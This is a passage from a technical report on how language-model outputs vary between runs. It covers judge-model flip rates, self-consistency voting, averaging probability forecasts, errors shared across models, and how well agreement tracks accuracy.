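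Grayzel calls the pattern suggestive, because it comes from only three models and nobody tested the same model on a single host. Four runs are also too few to show that DeepSeek was really less stable than Gemma, since a gap this size could easily arise by chance.

Many decisions can change between runs even when the standard deviations are this small. DeepSeek's standard deviation of 2.4 per cent is 4.8 proofs out of 200. If the decisions vary independently, the flip rate is about 2 × 4.8² / 200, or 23 per cent. The same calculation gives about 5 per cent for Gemma. These estimates are rough, and DeepSeek's would be too high if some hosts made it stricter or more lenient on every proof.

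### Receiving a single verdict

An average flip rate is a poor guide to any one case. In Ayyagari's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5 per cent of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the other 12.5 per cent, any given pair of runs disagreed about 40 per cent of the time. The overall average of 4.9 per cent matches neither group, and someone who sees only one verdict can't tell which group the case is in.

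Asking a second time identifies only some unstable cases. If the second verdict differs from the first, the case is unstable. If it is the same, the probability that the case belongs to the unstable group falls only from 12.5 to about 8 per cent, because even unstable cases usually produce the same verdict twice.

It is more useful to ask how close the decision was. A student who fails by half a mark has good reason to request another marking, while one who fails by 30 marks probably doesn't. A school that uses a judge model should recheck essays near the pass mark before it sends out results, even if the overall pass rate is the same in every run. AI developers who use single verdicts to label training data or flag unsafe replies should also recheck the close ones. A written explanation is a poor substitute for a score, since the model could argue soundly for either side in the legal cases.

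## Combining repeated answers by voting and averaging

If a single run is unreliable, one can ask the same question several times and combine the answers, taking a vote for choices or an average for numbers. Both methods usually give a steadier result. But a vote can make the final answer less likely to be right, and neither method removes an error that all the runs share.

### Self-consistency

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known voting method. The prompt includes a few worked examples so that the model reasons step by step. The researcher samples many replies at a temperature above zero, and a program extracts the final answer from each and returns the most common one. If five replies to a question about egg sales end in $18, $26, $18, $14 and $18, the method returns $18.

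Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems when its answer was chosen by a vote among 40 replies, compared with 56.5 per cent for a single greedy reply. All four models in the study are long obsolete. Wang and colleagues expected voting to work because different correct lines of reasoning lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to produce different answers. They also gave more weight to replies with a higher probability under the model, but this made almost no difference (74.1 per cent) because the probability per token was nearly the same for all of the model's solutions, right or wrong.

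The program extracts the text that follows the words "The answer is" in each reply. This works for numbers and multiple-choice options, but two long replies giving career advice would almost never match exactly, so nearly every reply would get one vote. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that the method needs a fixed set of possible answers, but suggested that it could extend to free text given a good measure of whether two replies agree.

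### When a vote helps

Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is right with probability p. A majority of five runs is right if at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

If p is 0.6, this comes to 68 per cent, so the vote helps. If p is 0.4, it comes to 32 per cent, so the vote does harm. More votes make both effects stronger:

| Chance that a run is right | One run | 5 votes | 25 votes |
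|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 60% | 60% | 68% | 85% |
| 80% | 80% | 94% | over 99% |
| 40% on half the questions, 80% on the others | 60% | 63% | 58% |

The last row shows why a model's average accuracy doesn't reliably predict whether voting will help. As more answers are combined, accuracy first rises because voting quickly corrects errors on the easier questions, then falls as voting converges on the wrong answers to the harder ones.

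When there are many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes. If 40 per cent of runs give the right number and the rest are scattered over six wrong numbers, the right number will usually get the most votes. A yes-or-no verdict has only one wrong answer, which gets all the votes from mistaken runs, so the right answer needs more than half the votes to win.

Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, measured how often voting lowered accuracy on 198 graduate-level science questions for two small and fairly old models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A vote among 64 replies was less likely to be right than a single reply on 57 per cent of the questions for Qwen and 66 per cent for Llama. Voting still raised average accuracy from 34.2 to 36.9 per cent for Qwen and from 27.3 to 31.3 per cent for Llama, because accuracy on some questions rose by as much as 66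 or 70 points. Using agreement among the first few replies to decide which questions needed a full vote did not improve accuracy.

Stronger models make fewer errors for voting to correct. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that combining 15 replies raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on competition mathematics from 98 to 99.6 per cent, at about 15 times the cost. Loo considers this wasteful, although it removed four fifths of the errors. The weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gained only 0.4 points from 20 replies on questions that require facts from several documents. On mathematics, its accuracy fell slightly beyond 15 replies. Loo attributes the fall to occasional bad replies, but it could also come from a mixture of easy and hard questions, as in the table. Loo did not test an ordinary vote count, so the fall could also come from the second model used to choose the most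 consistent answer.

Taking the majority of a few runs also does little to stabilise the answer to a close question. In the earlier interest-rate example, 41.5 per cent of runs concluded "yes", and two runs disagreed 49 per cent of the time. If each answer were the majority of five runs, two answers would still disagree 45 per cent of the time. Reducing this to 8 per cent would take about 100 runs per answer.

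### Voting on free text

Chen, Aksitov and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation*, sample several replies, usually eight, put them all into a new prompt, and ask the model to select the most consistent one. No program has to extract or match the answers. In one of their examples, each reply was a different list of names, and the model picked the list whose names came up most often in the others.

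Chen and colleagues found that asking a model to choose the most consistent of its replies worked about as well on mathematics as an ordinary vote. On school mathematics, accuracy was lower with 16 replies than with eight, possibly because the model miscounted or struggled with the longer prompt. On open questions about common misconceptions, the method raised the share of truthful answers from 62.1 per cent with greedy decoding to 67.7 per cent for PaLM 2-L, and from 79.8 to 82.5 per cent for GPT-3.5. For summaries, asking for the most detailed reply gave better results than asking for the most consistent one.

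Later methods avoid asking a model to count. Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, trained special tokens that summarise each reply as a list of numbers, then chose the reply closest in meaning to the rest. This added less than 1 per cent to the running time. Ontalvilla, Azkune and Ormazabal (2026), in *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency*, used a separate model to turn each reply into such a list, then grouped similar replies and returned the one nearest the centre of the largest group.

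They tested it on Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-8B with up to 256 replies. Compared with picking a reply at random, it gained up to 17 points on mathematics and 4 on programming, but only about 1 point on summaries, the most open-ended of the three tasks. It kept improving as they added replies, while universal self-consistency often got worse.

None of these tasks asked for advice or a verdict, where similarly worded replies can reach opposite conclusions. For those, it is safer to extract the conclusions first and vote on them, as when measuring the spread. The user should also see the vote count, because a reply chosen from a six-to-four split looks the same as one chosen from a unanimous ten.

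Other methods write a new reply instead of choosing one. *Sample, Align, Synthesize* (2025) lines up several replies to find what they have in common and builds a new text from them. *Compute as Teacher* (2025) reports that a newly written answer differed from the majority vote on 5 to 7 per cent of questions and was right in 82 to 86 per cent of those cases. On about 1 per cent of questions, it was right even though every original reply was wrong, which is impossible with voting. But with open-ended advice, merging can produce a compromise that none of the replies supports. A comparison prompt in *Sample, Align, Synthesize* guards against this by telling the model to abstain if the texts are too different.

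### Averaging forecasts

Averaging probability forecasts is safer than voting, because the average can never have a worse Brier score than the individual forecasts have on average. This follows from the equation behind the earlier Prophet Arena estimates. To derive it, let p be the forecast from one run, m the model's average forecast over many runs, and y the outcome (1 or 0). Then:

(p − y)² = (p − m)² + 2(p − m)(m − y) + (m − y)²

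Now average both sides over all runs. The first term on the right becomes the variance between runs. The middle term becomes zero, because forecasts above m cancel those below it. The last term is the same for every run. This leaves:

expected Brier score of one run = Brier score of the average forecast + variance between runs

Suppose a model forecasts whether a ceasefire will hold, and gives it a 10 per cent chance in half of the runs and 90 per cent in the other half. If the ceasefire holds, the squared errors are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. The average forecast of 50 per cent has a squared error of 0.25, and the difference of 0.16 is the variance of the forecasts across runs. The average forecast is better, but it doesn't show that the model gave two very different answers.

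Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the same identity for a fixed set of forecasts and trace it to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby. The guarantee applies only to the average run. A single run can still beat the averaged forecast by luck, as *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) notes. The forecasting system in that paper often averages log-odds instead of probabilities, which keeps confident forecasts more extreme. For forecasts of 90 and 99 per cent, the ordinary average is 94.5 per cent and the log-odds average is 96.8 per cent. The proof above does not cover log-odds averaging, which did not consistently do better than averaging probabilities.

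### The AIA Forecaster

With k independent runs, the variance between runs contributes only 1/k as much to the expected score. This makes it possible to work backwards from published scores to the spread. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which ten agents search the news separately and each make a forecast. On questions from ForecastBench, a standard forecasting test, one randomly chosen forecast scored 0.1182 and the mean of ten scored 0.1140. If the runs are independent, averaging ten of them removes nine tenths of the variance:

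variance between runs = (0.1182 − 0.1140) / 0.9 ≈ 0.0047

The square root is 0.068, so forecasts for the same question typically differed from their average by about 7 percentage points. A second comparison in the paper gives 0.1199 for a single forecast, which would imply 8 points. Both estimates exceed the 2 points Fezzi measured directly, but Fezzi's figure is a median, and a few large jumps can raise these estimates much more than a median.

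By the same formula, an unlimited number of runs would score about 0.1135. Five runs give 80 per cent of the possible gain and ten give 90 per cent. Similarly, Alur and colleagues found that the score on 1,610 prediction-market questions improved sharply from one forecast to five but only modestly from five to fifteen. Turtel and colleagues got a similar benefit from taking the median of five forecasts, which improved the score of the version of their model trained on the Brier score from 0.1655 to 0.1610.

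Alur and colleagues also tried to improve on a simple average by giving all ten forecasts, with their reasoning, to another model:

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 or 0.1199 |
| A model picks the best of the ten | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes its own forecast | 0.1168 |
| Mean of the ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of the ten | 0.1138 |
| An agent researches the disagreements | 0.1125 |

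The model that picked the best forecast did no better than a random choice. On 7.2 per cent of questions, its pick was no more accurate than the three worst of the ten forecasts. Any method that returns one of the original forecasts keeps that run's noise, so it must choose well just to match the average. The model that wrote its own forecast also did worse than the mean, and Alur and colleagues noticed that such models tend to overweight outliers.

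The successful agent looked for points on which the ten forecasts disagreed, such as how often similar events had happened in the past, and then searched for the answers. Its new forecast replaced the mean only if the agent reported high confidence in the change. The gain of 0.0015 over the mean is small, but the method uses disagreement between runs to decide what to research further, instead of only averaging the forecasts.

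Correcting a consistent error produced a larger gain. The forecasts tended to be too close to 50 per cent, so Alur and colleagues multiplied the log-odds of the averaged forecast by √3, which turns 60 per cent into about 67 and 80 per cent into about 92. This improved the score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Averaging more runs could not have corrected this error, because the runs shared it.

### What tournament winners do

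Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") forecast real events. In the second quarter of 2025, 54 bot-makers took part. The winning bot combined two forecasts from Claude Sonnet 3.7 (later Sonnet 4), two from o4-mini and one from o3. One of Metaculus's own simple bots came second. It searched for news once, asked o3 for five forecasts with the same prompt and combined them. Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered more than the prompt or any additional software.

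Most winners now combine forecasts. In surveys, 76 per cent of winners who responded in the last quarter of 2024 took a mean or median of repeated forecasts, and 86 per cent of winners in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. The surveys did not compare otherwise identical bots, so they do not show how much combining helped. But some bot-makers who cut the number of forecasts to save money reported that it backfired.

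Eleven Metaculus analyses up to May 2026, together with outside research, support combining three to seven forecasts per question from different model families. Small, informal tests of averaging across personas found little or no benefit.

### Errors that all the runs share

Averaging works best when errors are unrelated. If n forecasts have errors with the same variance σ², and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, then:

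variance of the average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) / n]

With ρ = 0, ten forecasts reduce the variance to a tenth. With ρ = 0.9, they reduce it only to 91 per cent, and no number of forecasts could bring it below 90 per cent. Another way to express this is the effective number of independent forecasts:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Ten forecasts with ρ = 0.9 are equivalent to only 1.1 independent forecasts. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) uses this example to explain why running each of four models ten times brought almost no improvement on average in a tournament about the prospects of new ventures. Running a cheap model repeatedly could not substitute for using a better one.

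This is compatible with treating the AIA Forecaster's runs as independent. On any one question, knowing that one run came out above the model's average doesn't help predict whether the next will. But every run's error includes the gap between that average and the outcome, so across many questions the errors of different runs are strongly correlated. In the earlier kitchen example, the model whose answer is always "4 weeks" is still two weeks off after a thousand runs, and the perfect agreement may make the error more convincing.

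Different models can share errors too. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for forecasts on 568 resolved Metaculus questions. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models count as only about 1.2 independent forecasters.

That description is too strong, because part of the correlation comes from the events themselves. If two people forecast 50 per cent for every toss of a fair coin, their errors are always identical, although neither has made a mistake. Spiro also found that all three models' forecasts were too high on average, by 12, 7 and 14 points, which is clearer evidence of shared bias. Averaging the three would leave a bias of 11 points.

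### Combining different models

Adding answers from a second model helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Aitchison and colleagues compared ways of dividing five forecasts among Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained for forecasting. On 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, the best combination used two forecasts from the trained model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok.

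Grok was only the third most accurate model on its own, but leaving it out lowered the combined score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant forecast of 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar. The test allowed at most three forecasts from one model, so we don't know how well five from the best model would have done. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, which tends to exaggerate its advantage.

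*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. The most accurate models would form the best group if their errors were independent, but when errors are correlated, a more varied group can do better despite lower average accuracy. Models are not always that varied, however. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), several models mostly agreed in their forecasts for 104 football matches, and averaging those forecasts improved on the average model's Brier score by only 0.0047, when scores ranged from 0.506 to 0.546.

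The largest comparison dates from September 2026. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker models could match the best one. They divided 70 forecasters from ForecastBench into 16 overlapping groups, excluded the most accurate forecaster in each group, and tested all 1,121 pairs of the others. Half of the questions served to fit a weight for each model, and the other half to score the result:

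| Result | Fitted weights | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| Groups in which at least one pair matched or beat the best model | 11 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| Pairs that matched or beat the best model | 28% | 6% |
| Pairs that did at least as well as both of their members | 96% | 66% |

The first row is the most favourable, because it counts a group as a success if any pair in it succeeded. The second row is more relevant to someone who has to choose a pair in advance, and there even the fitted weights usually failed to match the best model. The weights did not have to add up to 1, so fitting could also correct forecasts that were too high overall. However, a control experiment suggested that such corrections to individual models did not generally explain the gains. The number of successful groups was 11 with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

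Peng and colleagues show that the choice of models and weights matters more than the number of models. But fitting weights requires many past questions with known outcomes, which someone asking for career advice does not have.

### Opinion fuzzing

Voting and averaging reduce repeated answers to one and usually discard the spread among them. "Opinion fuzzing", proposed in December 2025, treats that spread as a result in itself. The user varies the model, the wording of the question and the model's persona, such as an expert or a sceptic, then examines which of these variations affect the answer.

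In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a user asks a model how likely US solar capacity is to exceed 500 gigawatts by 2030 and gets an answer of about 65 per cent. The user then tries 20 wordings on five models. When told to answer as a policy analyst, GPT-5 consistently gives about 45 per cent. Asking whether the target "is achievable" raises the estimate by about 12 percentage points. Four replies above 90 per cent rest on the assumption that the government will vigorously carry out its clean-energy law. The user settles on 55 to 65 per cent and now knows which assumptions matter.

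A more speculative version lets a language model plan the experiment. It might use 50 calls from a budget of 400 to look for unusual patterns and 300 to investigate them. Alternatively, the same budget could cover four runs of each of 20 wordings on each of five models, which would separate the effects of wording and model from run-to-run noise.

At late-2025 prices, 400 short calls cost about $3.80 with Claude Opus 4.5, $1.33 with GPT-5 and $0.11 with DeepSeek V3.2, assuming replies of about 200 words and no web searches. If reasoning raised each reply from 250 tokens to 5,000, the Opus bill would be about $51. Spending that much may be reasonable for an investment decision, but not for choosing a restaurant.

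The method cannot supply knowledge that none of the models have, and if they all share a bias, it may produce a narrow range around the wrong answer. Simulated personas may also differ in ways that real experts do not. The extra 12 points in the solar example could be a correct response to a change of meaning, since "Is it achievable?" and "Will it happen?" are different questions. Even if two wordings mean the same thing and one produces higher forecasts, the experiment doesn't show which forecast is closer to the truth.

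## Whether a model that agrees with itself is right

In tests on questions with an answer key, an answer that changes between runs is much more likely to be wrong, but many answers that never change are wrong too. People often treat a repeated answer as correct, for example when they take a vote across samples or automatically accept an answer that most samples agree on.

### Agreement and accuracy in 265,000 samples

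*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested the assumption that a model that agrees with itself is right, using 265,000 samples from GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, mini and nano. 53 students on a graduate computer science course collected the samples, using prompts they wrote themselves. Each student compared two models or two kinds of prompt on the same questions, asking every question 50 times at temperature 1. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options, and from AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

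For each question, Ding compared the agreement share with whether the most common answer was right. The rank correlation between the two was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and question set, but never strong. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.38 on the science questions and from 0.31 to 0.59 on mathematics. One likely reason for the lower range on science is that mistaken runs agree by accident more often when a question has three wrong options than when it has 999 wrong numbers, as in mathematics.

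The next table covers the science questions. Each entry is one runner's result for one question, and the last column is calculated from the other figures and each model's overall accuracy.

| Model | Entries with at least 80% agreement | Wrong among these | Wrong among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, told to reason step by step | 59% | 28% | 62% |
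| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 65% |

When agreement was low, every model was wrong about two thirds of the time. When agreement was high, with at least 40 of 50 samples matching, error rates varied far more between models. GPT-4.1's samples agreed most often, yet 48 per cent of its high-agreement answers were wrong, only 4 points below its overall error rate of 52 per cent.

Some of the agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions, the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer fell from 50 to 29 per cent, and that answer had the same content under every order on only 35 per cent of questions. Repeating an unchanged prompt cannot reveal a preference for a position, because the same answer is in that position every time.

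The students did not record which version of each model they used, so Ding repeated the main comparison with known versions, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had the higher average agreement share (0.89 against 0.82 for mini), and both models got 48 per cent right. A few of the science questions seem to be ambiguous or to have a wrong answer key, so some of the consistent "errors" may be correct answers.

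GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and the main audit included no models trained to reason at length. Ding added an exploratory check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, with ten samples for each of 48 science questions and no control over temperature. Among answers with at least 80 per cent agreement, 43 per cent were wrong for Haiku, 20 per cent for Sonnet and 36 per cent for Opus. Opus had the highest agreement, but its majority answers were correct less often than Sonnet's (58 per cent against 63 per cent). This resembles the GPT-4.1 result, but the difference in accuracy is only about two questions.

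### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error "self-consistent" when a model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples all mean the same thing. They counted these errors on science and trivia questions in nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. Repeating a question would therefore miss a larger share of the errors in larger models.

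Researchers usually score an error detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions, semantic entropy scored 0.88 on errors that varied and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. The low second score is expected because an error that never varies has a semantic entropy of zero.

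Other detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors, which is more telling. Tan and colleagues trained a small classifier on Llama's hidden states, and its score fell from 0.92 on varying errors to 0.79 on self-consistent ones. Adding the hidden states of a second model that read the same answer raised the lower score to 0.87. The second model probably helped because it was prone to different errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

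Models seem to share more errors on multiple-choice questions, which offer fewer ways to be wrong. In Ding's check, when GPT-4.1 and either Claude Haiku or Claude Sonnet both missed a science question, they chose the same wrong option in 20 of 29 cases, about twice the rate expected by chance. Two models may therefore agree only because they make the same error, though disagreement between them is still a useful warning.

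Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 800 finance questions, most of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the options, paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants of each alteration. Their consistency score, from 0 to 1, therefore reflects changes to the question as well as chance variation between runs.

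| Consistency | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Below 0.8 | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

In Zhang and colleagues' data, inconsistent answers were nearly six times as likely to be wrong as highly consistent ones. Keeping only the highly consistent answers would have cut the error rate from 8.7 to 5.8 per cent, but 60 per cent of the errors would have remained. Zhang and colleagues stress these remaining errors, 78 per cent of which were identical under every variant. However, 90 per cent of all answers had high consistency, so if consistency were unrelated to correctness, 90 per cent of the errors would have had it too, rather than 60.

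How often high-agreement answers are right depends heavily on how hard the questions are for the model. In Zhang's test, 94 per cent of the consistent answers were right. In Ding's, the figure for GPT-4.1 was 52 per cent. Bahuguna tested two small models on graduate-level science, counting answers with agreement of 75 per cent or more. Of these, 52.5 per cent were right for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6 per cent for Llama-3-8B, where guessing would give 25 per cent. An answer with 90 per cent agreement therefore doesn't necessarily have a 90 per cent chance of being right, and estimating that chance from agreement requires knowing how the model performs on similar questions.

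### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Reasoning models usually also differ from ordinary ones in training and size, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of reasoning. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, which can answer with or without a reasoning passage while keeping the same weights (the numbers it learned in training). Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B answered each of 1,171 questions from five sets eight times with reasoning and eight times without.

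Althoubi measured the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question match. If there are n wrong answers and a particular one occurs nₐ times:

collision index = sum over the different wrong answers of nₐ × (nₐ − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

Suppose four of the eight answers are wrong, three of them "12" and one "15". The index is (3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (4 × 3), or 0.5. It rose in all ten comparisons when reasoning was on:

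| Question set | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (harder mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (science, four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (general, ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

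The models made far fewer mistakes with reasoning on, and the questions they still got wrong might have been those with a tempting wrong answer. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions on which both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions, by a median of 0.12. A preference for certain option positions can't easily explain this either, because both modes used the same weights and options.

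With reasoning on, the average share of questions that fewer than half the samples answered correctly also fell, from 37 to 14 per cent. There were then fewer errors for voting to correct, but the remaining errors were more concentrated and so harder to outvote. According to Althoubi, the two effects roughly cancel.

Agreement remained a useful signal of correctness both with and without reasoning. For Qwen3-32B, its AUROC was 0.94 with reasoning and 0.96 without on MATH-500, and 0.83 and 0.89 on the other sets. Reasoning seems to weaken the signal slightly, though not on every set.

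Althoubi also uses the concentration of errors to explain Bahuguna's finding that agreement was a poor guide to which questions needed a vote. That can't be the full explanation, because neither of Bahuguna's models was a reasoning model. Bahuguna leaves the cause open.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, report what looks like the opposite result. They found that the longer models reason or act, the less consistent their failures become. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically, and they measured this with a quantity called error-incoherence:

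error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

In the earlier kitchen example, the model that always answers "4 weeks" has an error-incoherence of 0 and the one that alternates between 4 and 8 has one of 1, although their mean squared errors are equal. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variation between runs, not its size, so a model can become more accurate and more incoherent at the same time.

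Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 samples per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that prompted longer reasoning, but those questions were also harder. The researchers therefore split the replies to each question into a longer and a shorter half. The longer half was clearly more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter half. Software agents showed the same pattern when they took more actions than usual.

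This doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes the scatter, because a run may go on longer when its first steps lead to conflicting conclusions. When Hägele and colleagues allowed the models more reasoning, error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

The two papers do not conflict. Althoubi compared reasoning with no reasoning, while Hägele and colleagues compared longer with shorter reasoning in models that always reasoned. The measures also differ, because the collision index ignores correct answers and error-incoherence counts variation between right and wrong ones. Suppose a model answers a four-option question eight times, and the right answer is A:

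| Mode | Answers | Collision index | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 4 B, 4 C | 0.43 | 0.25 |
| Reasoning on | 4 A, 4 B | 1 | 0.5 |

The last column uses squared error, one of three versions that Hägele and colleagues tried. With reasoning on, all the wrong answers match, so the collision index rises. But the model now switches between the right answer and a single wrong one, so although its total error is smaller, a larger share of it comes from variance, and error-incoherence rises too. Asking the question again would reveal this kind of error, but not the error of a model that answered B all eight times.

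### Inconsistency as a warning in agents

The best evidence for using stability as a guide comes from agents. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models 200 questions that require facts from several documents. The agents could search for titles, retrieve a text or give a final answer, and each model attempted every question ten times at temperature 0.7. Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions the ten runs contained. In a separate test on 100 questions, three of the models also rated their own confidence from 0 to 100 after each run, and Mehta compared how well the ratings and the consistency of the runs predicted failure:

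| Model | Correct with 1 or 2 sequences | Correct with 4 or more | AUROC, consistency | AUROC, self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Consistency predicted moderately well whether an answer was right. The models' self-ratings predicted it barely better than chance, and combining the two did not improve on consistency alone. Consistency was more useful for deciding when to withhold an answer than for choosing one. Voting among three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed raised it to 87 or 88 per cent for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, a gain of 6 to 14 points, but left 38 to 46 per cent of the questions unanswered. For Gemini, the gain was only about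 1 point.

Difficulty explains much of the link between consistency and accuracy, because hard questions make agents both less consistent and less accurate. Mehta estimated each question's difficulty from the four models' average accuracy. After controlling for difficulty, the correlation between the number of action sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini and −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, but it disappeared for Claude. This distinction may not matter to someone with a single question, because inconsistency is still a sign that the question is hard and the answer is more likely to be wrong.

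Claude was the most consistent and most accurate of the four, and 61 per cent of its errors were consistent, compared with 25 per cent of Llama's. The true figures may be lower because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong for their form, such as "Pasek and Paul" where the key had "Pasek & Paul". These grading mistakes accounted for about 30 per cent of the consistent errors on the hardest questions. Checking for disagreement would still miss a larger share of the errors in the more accurate model, as the results from Tan and colleagues would suggest.

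### Questions without an answer key

All of these tests needed an answer key to count errors, but part of the case against unstable answers rests on arithmetic that needs no key. If a question has one right answer, the share of runs that are right can't exceed the share that give the most common answer. If six of ten runs conclude that a contract covers a loss and four conclude that it doesn't, at most 60 per cent are right, whatever the correct reading is. If all ten agree, the limit is 100 per cent, so the arithmetic can't show whether they are right.

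The rule fails when several answers are acceptable, as with the two equally good restaurants.

Disagreement can reflect the difficulty of the subject instead of poor judgment. Ramdowar (2026), in *When AI Advisors Agree*, examined 928 three-month forecasts of asset prices from iPulse AI, the investment research platform where Ramdowar works. Each forecast combined the views of seven differently prompted Gemini "advisors", so their disagreement reflects the prompts as well as chance. The average error was 10.3 percentage points in the quarter of forecasts where the advisors disagreed least and 21.1 points in the quarter where they disagreed most. But always predicting no change in price gave almost the same errors, 9.9 and 21.2 points. The advisors disagreed most about volatile assets, which are hard to forecast.

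The advisors' combined forecasts were usually close to zero, so their errors were bound to resemble those of a rule that always predicts no change. The comparison therefore had little chance of revealing skill. Disagreement among the advisors was still a valid sign that a forecast might be far off. Agreement was not evidence of skill, because even the forecasts that matched most closely did no better than predicting no change.

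Uncertainty can be estimated without repeated runs. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, trained a small model to turn a single forecast into a range of plausible probabilities, using past outcomes and the spread of human forecasts. The width of that range predicted errors more reliably than the forecasting model's stated confidence.

In the counts from Zhang and colleagues, low consistency was stronger evidence that an answer was wrong than high consistency was that it was right. Low consistency was 5.3 times as common among wrong answers as among right ones, while high consistency was only 1.5 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones. If an answer had an even chance of being right beforehand, low consistency would raise the probability that it is wrong to 84 per cent, but high consistency would raise the probability that it is right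 to only 61 per cent.

Nobody can calculate such ratios for career advice or treatment preferences, because the answers can't be sorted into right and wrong. For open-ended safety questions, Hägele and colleagues could measure how much the replies varied but not their bias, because bias can only be measured against a target answer. Agreement may be even weaker evidence for yes-or-no verdicts, because all mistaken runs give the same wrong answer. If ten runs split six to four on whether to accept a job, the user has good reason to distrust any one of them. If all ten runs produce "accept", the user knows that the model gives this advice reliably but has only weak evidence that the advice is good.

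## Stated conviction compared with stability

Someone who reads a single reply can judge its stability only by how confident it sounds, and tests since 2024 suggest that this is a poor guide to whether another run would give the same answer. Models often state answers that change from run to run about as confidently as answers that never change.

### Conviction about an event and about a forecast

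A reply can express conviction with a number ("I'm 90 per cent sure") or a hedge such as "probably". It can also sound sure by omitting hedges, as in "Take the Berlin job."

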